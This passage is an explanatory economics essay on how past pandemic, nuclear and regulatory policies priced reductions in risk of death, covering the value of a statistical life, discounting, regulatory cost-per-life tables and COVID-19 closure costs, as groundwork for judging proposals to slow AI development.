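# Trading economic growth for lower catastrophe risk: the record in pandemic, nuclear and climate policy, and its use in deciding whether to delay AI

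## The question and the units it needs

Governments and the public sometimes accept lower incomes in return for a smaller chance of disaster. In 2020 most governments closed businesses and schools to slow the spread of COVID-19. Nuclear regulators require safety equipment that raises the cost of electricity, and some countries have shut down working reactors. Climate policies make fossil fuels more expensive in order to limit warming decades from now. Each policy has a cost in money and an intended effect on risk. Dividing the cost by the reduction in risk gives a price per unit of risk reduction, and economists have long calculated such prices for rules on road safety and air pollution.

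Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) raises the same kind of trade. If slowing its development would reduce income but also lower the chance of a catastrophe, how much income would be worth giving up? Earlier policies may help answer this, because they show what people gave up when the money and the danger were real. The economist Charles Jones has compared AI with COVID-19 in this way. But such comparisons need common units, and the usual units come from hazards that kill a few people at a time.

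### The proposals to slow AI

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), he expected AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. A slowdown would postpone some of those gains. He weighed them against the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and the possibility that developers lose control of their systems. He argued that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent it on safety research. He didn't quantify that reduction, and we need a number to compare it with the postponed gains.

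At the end of November, Amodei (2026) followed up with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed principles for legislation, including a speed limit on the use of AI to build better AI. A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a new and significantly more capable model to improve later models. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei still rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

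A waiting period of a given length does not delay AI by the same length. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement to a model, postponed the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait postponed the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week training delay postponed them by only two or three days, since research would continue in the meantime. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the delay to a later milestone, AI far beyond human ability, at 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37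 days for a 14-day one. Both sets of results fall well short of a year or two, but they do not confirm each other independently because they come from the same group's model.

Lifland wants a far longer delay, with a pause in AI research as soon as possible and then many years of slow development under an international agreement. The delays under discussion therefore range from days to many years, and their costs must differ at least as widely.

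### The value of a statistical life

Money spent on reducing one risk is not available for anything else, so governments put a finite value on safety whether or not they state it. Lost earnings are an incomplete measure of that value. Courts use lost earnings and medical costs to compensate bereaved families, but *The global COVID-19 mortality cost report card* points out that this sum leaves out the loss to the person who died.

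Economists use the value of a statistical life (VSL) instead. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains it with an example in EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*. Take 100,000 people, and a policy that would lower each person's risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. Suppose that on average they would pay $100 each for it. Across the whole group the policy means one fewer expected death, and the group would pay 100,000 × $100 = $10 million. The VSL of this group is $10 million. In general,

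VSL = (amount a person would pay) ÷ (reduction in that person's risk of death).

The $10 million figure is a price for small changes in risk, equivalent to $10 for each one-in-a-million chance of dying. Nobody in the example has offered $10 million for anything, and the figure does not measure what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

Researchers have two main ways to estimate what people would pay for a lower risk of death. The first is to observe their behavior, especially in the labor market. Suppose one job pays $1,400 more a year than another and carries an extra annual risk of death of 1 in 10,000, but is otherwise identical. If workers are just willing to take the riskier job, their VSL is $1,400 ÷ 0.0001, or $14 million. Real jobs differ in many other ways, which researchers have to adjust for statistically, and workers may misjudge the dangers they face.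 Purchases of helmets and smoke detectors provide similar evidence. The second way is to ask people in surveys what they would pay for a hypothetical reduction in risk. Surveys can cover risks that have no market price, but respondents don't actually have to pay. According to the OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment*, US agencies have historically relied on behavior and European agencies on surveys, though US agencies now use both.

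The values of a statistical life that US agencies use have risen. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) a central value of $14.1 million, with a low value of $6.6 million and a high value of $21.5 million. The Department of Transportation (DOT) uses $14.2 million for 2025, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). Many studies use a round $10 million, which fits the late 2010s better, since the DOT value was $10.2 million for 2017 and $11.6 million for 2020. Most of the increase since then reflects inflation and higher real incomes, so anyone comparing a 2020 study with a 2026 policy has to put both into dollars of the same year. The EPA's long-standing default of $7.4 million is in 2006 dollars and also has to be converted.

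Values elsewhere are mostly lower. The OECD recommends starting values of $7.1 million to $8.5 million for its member states and other high-income countries, and about $1 million for low- and middle-income countries. Official values can jump when an agency revises its method. New Zealand's transport agency raised its value from NZ$5 million to NZ$12.5 million between 2022 and 2023.

In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, saying the estimates were too uncertain. Its administrator, Lee Zeldin, told critics that the agency would still consider lives saved (ABC News, 2026). Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, objected that the agency still reported the costs to industry in dollars, although those are also uncertain. Their objection seems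 right as far as it goes, because an analysis that counts uncertain costs in full but puts no dollar value on uncertain benefits will be biased toward doing nothing.

### The value of a year of life

A VSL treats the deaths of a 30-year-old and an 85-year-old alike. Some analysts prefer to count the years of life a policy saves, which requires a value for one year of life.

HHS derives this value from the VSL. An American aged 40 can expect to live another 40.7 years. Analysts usually discount later years, counting a distant year for less than a near one. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the 40.7 years are equivalent to 23.1, and dividing the $14.1 million VSL by 23.1 gives about $611,000 per year of life. At 7 percent, they are equivalent to 13.7, and the value rises to about $1.03 million. Without discounting, it is about $346,000. For the same VSL, the choice of discount rate can therefore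 roughly triple the value of a year of life.

Other methods give similar values. The economist W. Kip Viscusi has estimated the value of a life-year both directly from labor-market data and by division. When he uses fatality rates by industry and occupation, his results range from $600,000 to $800,000 at a 3 percent rate (summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year*, 2026). The direct method gives the larger values. In *Monetary values of increasing life expectancy*, Hammitt and Tuncel (2023) asked people about changes in their chances of survival and found an average of about $500,000.

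The choice between lives and life-years matters most when the victims are old, as they mostly were in the COVID-19 pandemic. Someone with ten years left to live has about 8.5 life-years after discounting at 3 percent. At $611,000 per discounted year, preventing that person's death is worth about $5.2 million, a little over a third of the full VSL. The EPA's guidance applies the same VSL at every age.

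### Three ways to state a price

The *cost per life saved* is a policy's total cost divided by the number of deaths it prevented or was expected to prevent. It can be compared with the VSL, which describes what people would pay. A safety rule that costs $500 million and prevents 100 deaths has a cost per life saved of $5 million, so with a VSL of $14.1 million it is worth having. If it prevented only ten deaths, the cost per life saved would be $50 million and the rule would not be worth having.

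Policies against disasters often prevent no deaths that anyone can count, because the disaster would probably not have happened anyway. A more natural unit for these policies is the *cost per percentage point of risk*. A policy that spends $300 billion to lower the chance of some disaster from 3 percent to 2 percent costs $300 billion per percentage point, and removes a third of the risk. Comparing this cost with the safety rule requires assuming a death toll. If the disaster would kill 10 million people, the policy prevents 100,000 expected deaths, at $3 million per life saved. If it would kill 1 million people, the cost is $30 million per life saved. The first figure is far below the VSL and the second is more than twice the VSL, so the result of the comparison depends on the assumed death toll.

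A cost can also be a *share of gross domestic product* (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces in a year. In an economy of $30 trillion, roughly the size of the American one, $300 billion is 1 percent of GDP. The share measures the burden of a policy but not its benefits. It is better than dollars for comparing countries and decades, because people with higher incomes pay more for safety. HHS assumes that the VSL rises in exact proportion to income. A policy that costs $3 million per life saved would be a bargain in a rich country, but that is about three times the starting value the OECD gives for poorer ones.

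### A loss for one year and a loss of growth

Two policies can cost the same share of income in one year but have very different total costs. A *level loss* lowers income by a fixed amount for certain years, and then income returns to its old path. A *growth loss* lowers income's growth rate, so income falls further below its old path every year.

An economy that would otherwise grow by 2 percent a year might lose 4 percent of its income for a single year and then recover completely. Or it might grow by 1.9 percent instead of 2 percent for thirty years, a difference too small to notice in any one year's statistics. In the second case, income after *t* years is (1.019 ÷ 1.02)^*t* of what it would have been.

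| | 4 percent lost for one year | 0.1 point off growth for thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfall in year 1 | 4.0% | 0.1% |
| Shortfall in year 10 | none | 1.0% |
| Shortfall in year 30 | none | 2.9% |
| Sum of the yearly shortfalls, years 1 to 30 | 4% of a year's income | 45% of a year's income |

The slower growth costs about eleven times as much over the thirty years. If growth then returns to 2 percent but the economy never makes up the lost growth, income stays 2.9 percent lower in every later year. Discounted at 3 percent, the losses after year thirty come to about 2.2 years of today's income, several times the losses during the thirty years. This result depends heavily on the discount rate and on whether the economy ever catches up.

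Delaying AI might produce something between the two patterns. If AI would raise the growth rate, and a delay only postpones the faster growth by a year, income falls behind what it would have been without the delay during that year, then stays behind by the same proportion for as long as the faster growth lasts.

### How a catastrophe differs from an ordinary hazard

A hazard that kills 40,000 people every year causes the same expected number of deaths as one that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 40 million people at once. A simple calculation with the value of a statistical life (VSL) would therefore give the same value to removing either hazard, but there are at least three reasons to hesitate before accepting that result.

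In the second case, the deaths happen at once. A society that loses 40,000 people over a year still has its hospitals, its power grid and the people who run them, but it might not if it lost 40 million together. The risk to each person may also be outside the range in which anyone has measured the VSL. According to the EPA, US environmental rules typically change a person's annual risk of death by at most 1 in 1,000. In the COVID-19 model of *Physical distancing versus testing with self-isolation for controlling an emerging epidemic*, the change approached 1 in 100, and the VSL had to be adjusted before it could be applied.

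The probability is also much harder to know. When a hazard kills forty thousand people a year, statisticians can estimate next year's toll quite well from past deaths. A disaster with a 1 in 1,000 annual chance would not occur at all in about nine centuries out of ten. Even a hundred years without a disaster would not establish that the chance is so low, since an annual risk of 3 percent still has about a 5 percent chance of producing such a century. A technology that has never existed before has no record at all. Amodei also rejects the picture of AI as a roll of dice with a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks the size of the risk depends on how developers build the systems and how governments respond, which would mean there is no single number to discover.

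Finally, the loss may be permanent. Countries have recovered from wars and epidemics, often within a generation. If a catastrophe ended civilization or killed everyone, there would be no recovery, and the loss would include all the people who would otherwise have lived later. The VSL does not count those people, because it is based on what people will pay for their own safety, as each of the 100,000 people in the EPA's example does for one year. Studies find that people will often pay more when a policy also protects others, which suggests that a price for private risks is too low for shared ones. But neither surveys nor job choices can show what people not yet born would pay.

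## How to work out what a past policy paid to reduce risk

Governments seldom record what they paid for each life they saved. Analysts have to calculate it from budgets, engineering reports and death counts, and two careful analysts can get very different costs for the same policy. Most of the difference comes from a few choices they make, which are easiest to follow in an invented example.

Suppose a country has 100 old dams, and the government orders their owners to strengthen them. Engineers estimate that each dam has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in any year, and that the work will lower this to 1 in 5,000 for the next 25 years. A failure would kill 100 people on average and destroy $100 million of property. The owners protest that the order will cost them $1.2 billion.

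### From the bill to a price

The analyst first works out the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the policy. Suppose the owners of 20 dams had already decided to do the same work, for $200 million. The order changes nothing at these dams, so the analyst leaves out both the $200 million and the deaths the work will prevent. A simple comparison of the country before and after the order would wrongly include both.

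The cost of the order is the value of the resources the country gives up, which may differ from what the owners pay. The owners' $1.2 billion consists of $1 billion for construction and $200 million for a new tax on dams. Construction is a real cost because the country can't use the same workers and concrete for anything else. The tax moves money from the owners to the government, so economists call it a transfer and leave it out. The owners also overlooked $100 million of electricity lost while the reservoirs are empty and $60 million of inspectors' time, both of which are real costs.

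Then comes the risk. At each of the remaining 80 dams, the annual chance of failure falls by 0.001 − 0.0002 = 0.0008. Over 25 years the order therefore prevents an expected

80 × 0.0008 × 25 = 1.6 failures,

which means 160 deaths and $160 million of damage to property. The avoided damage reduces the net cost of the order:

| Item | $ million |
|---|---|
| Construction at all 100 dams | 1,000 |
| Work that owners would have done anyway | −200 |
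| Lost electricity | +100 |
| Inspectors' time | +60 |
| Avoided damage to property | −160 |
| Net cost | 800 |

Dividing $800 million by 160 gives a cost of $5 million per life saved. This is well below the $14.1 million that HHS uses as the value of a statistical life, so the order looks worth its cost.

However, the calculation ignores timing. The owners pay at the start, while the order prevents deaths over 25 years. If the analyst discounts later deaths and damage at 3 percent a year, the price rises to $7.6 million. At 10 percent it rises to $15.5 million, and the order no longer looks worthwhile.

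### Estimates made before and after the decision

Suppose the engineers examine the old concrete during the work and find it sounder than they had assumed. The annual chance of failure was really 1 in 2,500. The order then prevents only 0.4 failures and 40 deaths. Since it also avoids less flood damage, its net cost rises to $920 million, and the undiscounted cost per life saved is $23 million.

The government believed it was paying $5 million per life when it gave the order, so that figure is the better evidence of what it was willing to pay. The after-the-fact figure of $23 million is the better measure of whether the order was a good use of money. It does not show that the government valued a life at $23 million or more, because officials did not know the order would cost that much.

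Waiting to count deaths would not necessarily show how much the strengthening work reduced the risk. On the engineers' original figures, the 80 dams had about a 13 percent chance of going 25 years without a failure even if nobody strengthened them, and a 67 percent chance with the work done, so 25 years without a failure would prove little about the work's effect.

Real forecasts can be wrong about both costs and benefits. In *A Review of the Record* (1986), John Morrall, an economist at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that reviews regulations, compared 44 US federal health and safety rules. He thought agencies tended to overstate how well their rules would work, so he lowered some of their estimates. For example, where an agency assumed that a safety rule would prevent every accident it covered, he often assumed it would prevent half. He mostly accepted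 the agencies' cost estimates. He thought agencies had reasons to make costs look low, but that businesses also tended to find cheaper ways to comply than expected.

### The average price and the price of the last unit

The $5 million is an average over 80 dams. Suppose 40 of them stand above towns, where a failure would kill 190 people, and 40 stand above farmland, where it would kill ten. Strengthening each group has a net cost of $400 million. This prevents 152 expected deaths in the towns, at $2.6 million each, but only eight on the farmland, at $50 million each.

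Economists call the cost of the last portion of safety the marginal cost. A government willing to pay up to $14.1 million per life would have exempted the farmland dams, even though the order as a whole costs well under that per life. The cost per life also varied within a proposed US rule on explosive grain dust. According to Morrall, most of the lives it would save were at large export elevators, while most of its cost fell on small country ones. The rule cost an average of $2.8 million per life saved, and the figure for small elevators must have been considerably higher.

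The marginal price is a better guide than the average to what a government would accept, because it is what officials paid for the last reduction in risk before they stopped. But analysts can seldom calculate it, because they rarely have the costs and effects of stricter and weaker versions of the same policy. Most of Morrall's figures are averages. If agencies tightened each rule until further safety became too expensive, the averages understate what they were prepared to pay.

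### What a decision shows about the price officials would accept

If the government knew that its order would cost $5 million per life saved and gave it anyway, it was willing to pay at least that much, and possibly much more. If it later rejects a similar order costing $50 million per life, the most it would pay is probably less than $50 million. The costs of adopted and rejected policies therefore give lower and upper bounds on the most a government would pay to save a life.

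Morrall's rules include 26 that agencies adopted, eight that they rejected and ten that were still proposals. The median cost per life saved was $2 million for the adopted rules and $289 million for the rejected ones, in 1984 dollars (consumer prices have roughly tripled since). The two ranges don't overlap in his full table, *The Cost of Various Risk-Reducing Regulations Per Life Saved*, where the most expensive adopted rule cost $132 million per life saved and the cheapest rejected one cost $142 million.

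| Rule | Decision | Cost per life saved (1984 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsible steering columns, 1967 | Adopted | $100,000 |
| Air bags or automatic seat belts, 1984 | Adopted | $300,000 |
| Asbestos at work, 1972 | Adopted | $7.4 million |
| Acrylonitrile at work, 1978 | Adopted | $37.6 million |
| DES, a hormone, in cattle feed, 1979 | Adopted | $132 million |
| Arsenic from glass manufacturing, 1986 | Rejected | $142 million |
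| Acrylonitrile at work, 1978 | Rejected | $308 million |
| Formaldehyde at work, 1985 | Proposed | $72 billion |

In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted a rule on acrylonitrile, an industrial chemical, that would save about seven lives a year, and rejected another that would save 0.6. Morrall puts the cost per life saved at $37.6 million for the adopted rule and $308 million for the rejected one. If OSHA had these figures, the most it would accept paying to save a life from this chemical was somewhere between the two. There is a similar gap for radiation. The EPA adopted rules for uranium mines at $6.9 million per life saved and for waste from active uranium mills at $53 million, but rejected rules for phosphorus plants at $270 million.

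These ranges are wide and don't prove that cost decided the outcome. Morrall said his data couldn't show how much cost mattered. Other researchers put the limit much lower. ACUS's *Federal Agency Valuations of Human Life* (1988), a report for a federal advisory body, describes a study of how four agencies handled cancer-causing substances. The agencies tended to regulate vigorously when protecting a life cost less than $2 million, but not when it cost much more. Yet in Morrall's table, 13 of the 14 adopted rules against cancer cost more than $2 million per life saved. Part of the conflict may arise because Morrall discounted at 10 percent and replaced some of the agencies' risk estimates with lower ones. His figures are therefore an imperfect record of what officials believed at the time.

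An analyst can calculate a rule's implied price years later, but if nobody estimated its costs or benefits at the time, that price is no evidence of what the rule's makers would have accepted. *Three Myths about Federal Regulation* (McLaughlin and Mulligan, 2020) lists as a myth the claim that most federal rules contain quantitative estimates of costs or benefits. The evidence is better where an agency compared the two. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* describes rules for which agencies calculated the point where health benefits would equal costs, or used the VSL to reject an option.

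The law may give even an official with good figures no choice about how much a rule costs. Morrall pointed out that US safety laws mostly required rules to be "reasonable" or "practicable", while several health laws required absolute or near-absolute protection. A very expensive rule under one of those health laws may show only that Congress didn't consider such a case when it wrote the law.

### Collections of prices and their critics

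Morrall's estimates of the cost per life saved vary widely between hazards. Across adopted and proposed rules, the median was $500,000 for rules against accidents and $37.6 million for rules against cancer. At those prices, $1 billion would save 2,000 people from accidents or 27 from cancer. Four rules on car design accounted for three-quarters of the lives that all the adopted rules would save. The estimates alone don't show whether this spread is a mistake or reflects what people care about.

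*Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) found the same pattern in a much larger collection of published estimates, covering 587 measures in the United States, from vaccination to pollution control. Tengs and colleagues divided the net cost of each measure by the years of life it saved and revised the estimates where they could to make them comparable.

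| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| All 587 measures | $42,000 |
| Medicine | $19,000 |
| Injury reduction | $48,000 |
| Toxin control | $2.8 million |

The median toxin control cost almost 150 times as much per year of life as the median medical measure. John Graham called the existing pattern of spending "statistical murder". In a follow-up study of 185 of the measures, he and Tammy Tengs calculated that the country could save another 60,200 lives a year without spending more, by moving money from expensive measures to cheap ones.

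The law professor Lisa Heinzerling checked the sources behind these numbers in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002). She reports that the EPA had put into effect only 11 of the 90 environmental measures in the follow-up study. Many of the others were bans on asbestos products that a court had overturned. Nine of the ten most expensive measures in the original collection were toxin controls that no agency ever carried out, so there was no spending on them to redirect to saving lives elsewhere. The most expensive of all, a control on chloroform from paper mills at $99 billion per year of life, was never even proposed.

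She also found the same measure listed more than once at very different costs. Two estimates for controlling arsenic from glass plants were $2.3 million and $51 million per year of life. In the follow-up study, controls on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants appeared five times. Taking the median of such a list gives extra weight to the measures studied most often.

In *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article* (2002), Tengs argued that nobody could know whether the measures were representative. She also said that experts she and Graham had consulted judged that some firms had adopted toxin controls voluntarily. Heinzerling found it implausible that firms would spend millions of dollars per life saved without being ordered to. In her *Reply to Dr. Tengs' Response* (2002), she added that she did not object to including measures that nobody had adopted, as long as nobody described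 them as adopted.

Her point about adoption matters most for finding past prices. A rejected measure gives at best an upper limit on the price, and a measure that nobody proposed gives no limit. The $2.8 million median describes the toxin controls that analysts had studied, including some that were never adopted. The country probably paid a good deal less for toxin control, because agencies often rejected the most expensive options on the ground that the costs exceeded the benefits.

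Both collections also undercount benefits other than longer lives. Many toxic substances cause illnesses that people survive, and some damage wildlife. Tengs and colleagues gave no credit for preventing either, which makes pollution controls look less cost-effective than they are. Tengs replied that medical and safety measures have uncounted benefits too. That is true, but a measure such as a helmet law has no environmental benefits, so the omission probably distorts the figures for environmental measures more. Morrall partly corrected for the problem by counting 50 avoided hospital stays, or two avoided permanent disabilities, as one avoided death.

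### The dispute over discounting

Discounting raises the estimated cost per death prevented especially for cancer rules, because cancer often develops decades after exposure. At the 5 percent rate that Tengs and Graham used, preventing a death thirty years from now counts as preventing less than a quarter of a death today. At Morrall's 10 percent, it counts as about one-seventeenth. Heinzerling considers discounting lives unjustified. She argues that a person who dies of cancer in thirty years still loses a whole life, and that the firm reduces people's exposure in the same year it pays for the controls.

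Heinzerling had made a similar case against Morrall's table in a 1998 article. In *Why we should discount the views of those who discount discounting*, Donohue set out how much each objection mattered. Morrall had found about 22 of the 44 rules too expensive. Heinzerling's objections to his selection of rules, his risk estimates and his inclusion of rules that agencies never adopted reduced the number to 11. Changing the discount rate from 10 percent to zero reduced it to two. Donohue thought her doubts about the selection were legitimate and suggested that she could have made a strong case for a rate below 10 percent, but he rejected a rate of zero.

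The standard argument against a zero discount rate for lives is that it would make waiting look better than acting. Suppose $1 million saves one life today. Invested at 5 percent, it would grow to about $2 million in 14 years and save two. If a life saved later counts in full, waiting seems better, and it would seem better again in 14 years. Economists call this the Keeler–Cretin paradox. Heinzerling replied that the cost of saving a life may rise in the meantime, and that nobody can go back and remove the pollution that people breathed 14 years earlier. Her reply works for a particular pollution rule, where the choice is to act now or never. It is a weaker defense of a zero rate for every policy, because governments do choose between programs that save lives at different times.

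High discount rates also lead to strange results. Heinzerling pointed out that at 5 percent, the deaths of a billion people 500 years from now would count for less than one death today. For policies against distant catastrophes, the choice of rate can affect the result more than anything the analyst learns about the hazard. The safest practice is to calculate the price at several rates, as in the dam example, and check whether the conclusion changes.

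Later collections are smaller. OMB published a table of the cost per year of life saved for ten rules from 1995 to 2000, mainly to illustrate the technical problems with such tables. One rule, on air pollution from oil refineries, saved more money than it cost.

### When lost income costs lives

A policy that reduces incomes can cause deaths of its own, because people with less money spend less on medical care, safer cars and other protection. Viscusi, whose work on the value of a life-year came up earlier, found a way to estimate how large a loss of income leads to one death. Suppose people spend money on their own safety up to the point where another $10 million would save one more life, which is what a VSL of $10 million implies. If they spend 20 cents of each extra dollar of income on safety, then a loss of $50 million in income reduces their spending on safety by $10 million, and one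 more person dies. In general,

income loss that causes one death = VSL ÷ (share of extra income spent on safety).

Viscusi originally put the share at roughly 0.2. With that share, Hammitt (2020) explains in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of covid-19*, people who pay the full VSL to reduce one risk get only about 80 percent of that reduction overall, because they have less left to spend on avoiding other dangers.

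More recent estimates put the share at about 0.1, which doubles the income loss that causes one death to around $100 million. Broughel and Viscusi (2017), in *Death by Regulation*, counted only spending on health, since people buy food, housing and transportation mainly for other reasons. They estimated that one death results from a loss of between $75.4 million and $123.2 million. Broughel and Viscusi (2021), in *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures*, raised the range to between $83.1 million and $133.8 million. Because a better house or car is also somewhat safer, the true share is probably above 0.1, and $100 million is probably too high. A range of $50 million to $100 million seems reasonable with a VSL of $10 million. The range rises in proportion to the VSL, so a VSL of $14.1 million gives about $70 million to $141 million.

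Other researchers have tried to measure the effect directly by comparing death rates at different incomes. For the United States, they found that a loss of only $8 million to $26 million (in 2015 dollars) leads to one death. These figures are hard to trust, because illness also reduces income, and people with more education tend to be both richer and healthier. If they were right, private spending on safety would also be strangely ineffective, because paying for one protection would increase people's other risks by nearly as much as it reduced the first.

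Windfalls are a cleaner test, but the results conflict. One study of Swedish lottery players found that winning lowered the chance of dying, while another found no effect on adult deaths. Broughel and Viscusi suspect that income matters most in childhood and that short studies of adults miss much of the effect. That's plausible, but it makes the claim hard to check. The question caused a political fight in 1992, when OMB held up an OSHA rule on air contaminants because its cost might cause more deaths than the rule prevented. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, objected that OMB was relying on a correlation between income and mortality.

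The correction makes little difference to the dam order as a whole, but it could cancel the benefit of strengthening the farmland dams. The order's net cost of $800 million causes 16 deaths if every $50 million lost causes one, or eight if it takes $100 million, so the order still saves at least 144 people on balance. The farmland dams account for half of the cost, and strengthening them prevents only eight deaths. At $50 million per death, that spending also causes eight deaths, so it saves nobody on balance.

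Adding these deaths to a policy's cost before comparing it with the VSL would count part of the loss twice, because the lost $800 million already includes the money that people would have spent on their own safety. The estimate is useful instead for testing whether a policy prevents more deaths than it causes. When other researchers applied this test to 24 federal regulations, most appeared to increase deaths, though the 24 together reduced them. The number of deaths a policy causes also depends on who pays for it. In one study that Broughel and Viscusi cite, the loss that led to one death was about twice as large among the richest fifth of the population as among the poorest fifth.

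If every $50 million to $100 million lost leads to one death, a loss of $1 trillion would lead to between 10,000 and 20,000 deaths. Viscusi applied his method to the US wars after September 11, 2001, and concluded that their cost may have led to the deaths of about twice as many Americans at home as died in the fighting, according to Vanderbilt University's *Post-9/11 wars may have killed twice as many Americans at home* (2019). Economists soon made similar calculations for COVID-19 restrictions.

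## What COVID-19 restrictions cost and what they bought

The response to COVID-19 is the largest recent case of countries giving up income to reduce a risk of death. Comparisons, including the one Charles Jones makes with AI, often use a loss of about 4 percent of GDP for the United States. Governments caused only part of that loss, because illness and customers' fear of infection would have reduced incomes even without government orders.

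### The loss of income in 2020

*Optimal pandemic control strategies and cost-effectiveness of COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical interventions* (Irons and Raftery, 2025) cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that inflation-adjusted US GDP was 3.5 percent lower in 2020 than in 2019. This comparison understates the loss, because the economy would probably have grown in 2020 without the pandemic. If it had grown by a typical 2 percent, the shortfall would be about 5.4 percent. Government statisticians have since revised the 3.5 percent fall to a little over 2 percent, which reduces the shortfall to about 4 percent.

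So 4 percent is a reasonable estimate of how much less the country produced in 2020 than it would have in a normal year. In an economy of about $21 trillion, that is $840 billion. To judge policy, though, 2020 should be compared with a pandemic year without restrictions, because governments could not choose a year without the virus. Many people would have stayed at home even without restrictions.

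### Private caution and government orders

Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, used cellphone records of customer visits to 2.25 million businesses to separate the effect of lockdown orders from the effect of fear. They compared similar businesses in counties that were under different orders at the same time but belonged to the same commuting zone, a group of counties that share a labor market. People in these counties faced a similar danger and heard the same news, so a difference in visits should show the effect of the order.

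Customer visits to businesses fell by 60 percentage points overall, but legal restrictions explained only 7 of those points. Visits started dropping before the orders took effect, and they tracked the number of COVID-19 deaths in the county. Customers also moved from large, busy stores to smaller, quieter ones in the same industry, as people afraid of infection would. When states lifted their orders, the recovery in visits was as modest as the orders' original effect. The orders did move customers from "nonessential" businesses to "essential" ones and from restaurants to grocery stores.

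The two economists later applied the method to seven states that brought back restrictions, including California and Pennsylvania. The Becker Friedman Institute, which published the update, again described the economic impact as modest. Lifting restrictions does little for growth while people still fear infection, as NBER's *Consumers' Fear of Virus Outweighs Lockdown's Impact on Business* explains.

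If government orders caused an eighth of the $840 billion GDP shortfall, they cost about $100 billion. Most of the shortfall would then have come from individuals cutting back out of fear rather than from government policy.

Store visits are an imperfect guide to GDP, however, and the method could understate the effect of the orders. An order in one county may alarm people in the next, and the comparison would count their reaction as private caution. The method could also overstate the effect if customers crossed the border to shops that were still open.

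Studies of employment often find a larger role for policy. Gupta and colleagues, whom Irons and Raftery cite, attributed 60 percent of the fall in the employment rate between January and April 2020 to state policies, with half of that share due to business closures and half to stay-at-home orders. But according to *Japan's voluntary lockdown*, one US study found no significant difference in new unemployment claims between states that had closed their schools and those that hadn't yet. The evidence across countries is also mixed. König and Winkler (2021), in *COVID-19*, compared GDP growth in 42 countries during the first three quarters of 2020. The death rate played an important role under some of their statistical methods, while the strictness of the lockdown was the more important cause under others.

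The orders therefore plausibly caused between about an eighth and three-fifths of the US loss, or $100 billion to $500 billion. König and Winkler also found that stricter measures lowered growth in one quarter but raised it in the next, as economies caught up. This suggests that, at least for output, the measures lowered the level rather than the long-run growth rate.

Government orders can still be worthwhile when people take many precautions on their own. Syverson told Chicago Booth that people take precautions only until the inconvenience equals the benefit to themselves. They don't fully count the danger of infecting others, so there is an economic case for requiring more caution than people would choose. Voluntary caution also has economic costs. In a simulation of the New York area, *The unequal effects of the health–economy trade-off during the COVID-19 pandemic* found a similar trade-off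 between health and income whether people changed their behavior out of fear or because of mandates. Low-income workers in customer-facing jobs faced the harshest trade-off in both cases.

### The price of closing businesses

Between March 19 and April 6, 2020, 45 US states ordered businesses they considered non-essential to close their premises. In a widely reported estimate from a 2020 draft, researchers at HEC Paris and Bocconi University calculated that these closures cost $169 billion and saved 29,000 lives, or about $6 million per life saved (HEC Paris, *$169 bn for 29,000 lives?*).

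The published version of the same study has very different figures. In *Causal effects of closing businesses in a pandemic*, Barrot, Bonelli and colleagues (2024) used each state's orders to list the industries that had to close. For every commuting zone, they then calculated the share of workers whose workplace was closed and who couldn't work from home. This share depended on the local mix of industries, so it varied between places in the same state in the same week. Where the share was 10 percentage points higher, total wages were about 9 percent lower, and about 0.2 fewer people per 10,000 died of COVID-19 each week. They made a similar comparison between publicly listed companies to study profits.

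For the whole country, they estimated that the closures cost firms $359 billion in profits and workers $173 billion in wages, a total of $532 billion. The number of lives saved depended on the model:

- An epidemic model, which takes account of how infections spread from week to week, gave 502,000 fewer COVID-19 deaths. The cost is then about $1.1 million per life saved.
- A simpler linear model gave 184,000 fewer deaths, at about $2.9 million each.
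- A version of the linear model that followed the effect over time gave only 82,000, at about $6.5 million each.

The epidemic model gives a larger number because preventing an infection this week also prevents some infections later. Barrot and colleagues estimated that about 70% of the effect carries over from each week to the next. Over time, a week of closures therefore prevents up to 3.3 times as many deaths as it does immediately (1 ÷ (1 − 0.7)).

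The researchers prefer the epidemic model, which makes sense because it counts later infections and the disease is contagious. But the estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval is $194 billion to $871 billion for the cost and 202,000 to 801,000 for the lives saved in the epidemic model. The researchers could not rule out that the closures did more harm than good. Still, $1 million to $3 million per life is a better summary of this research than the early draft's $6 million.

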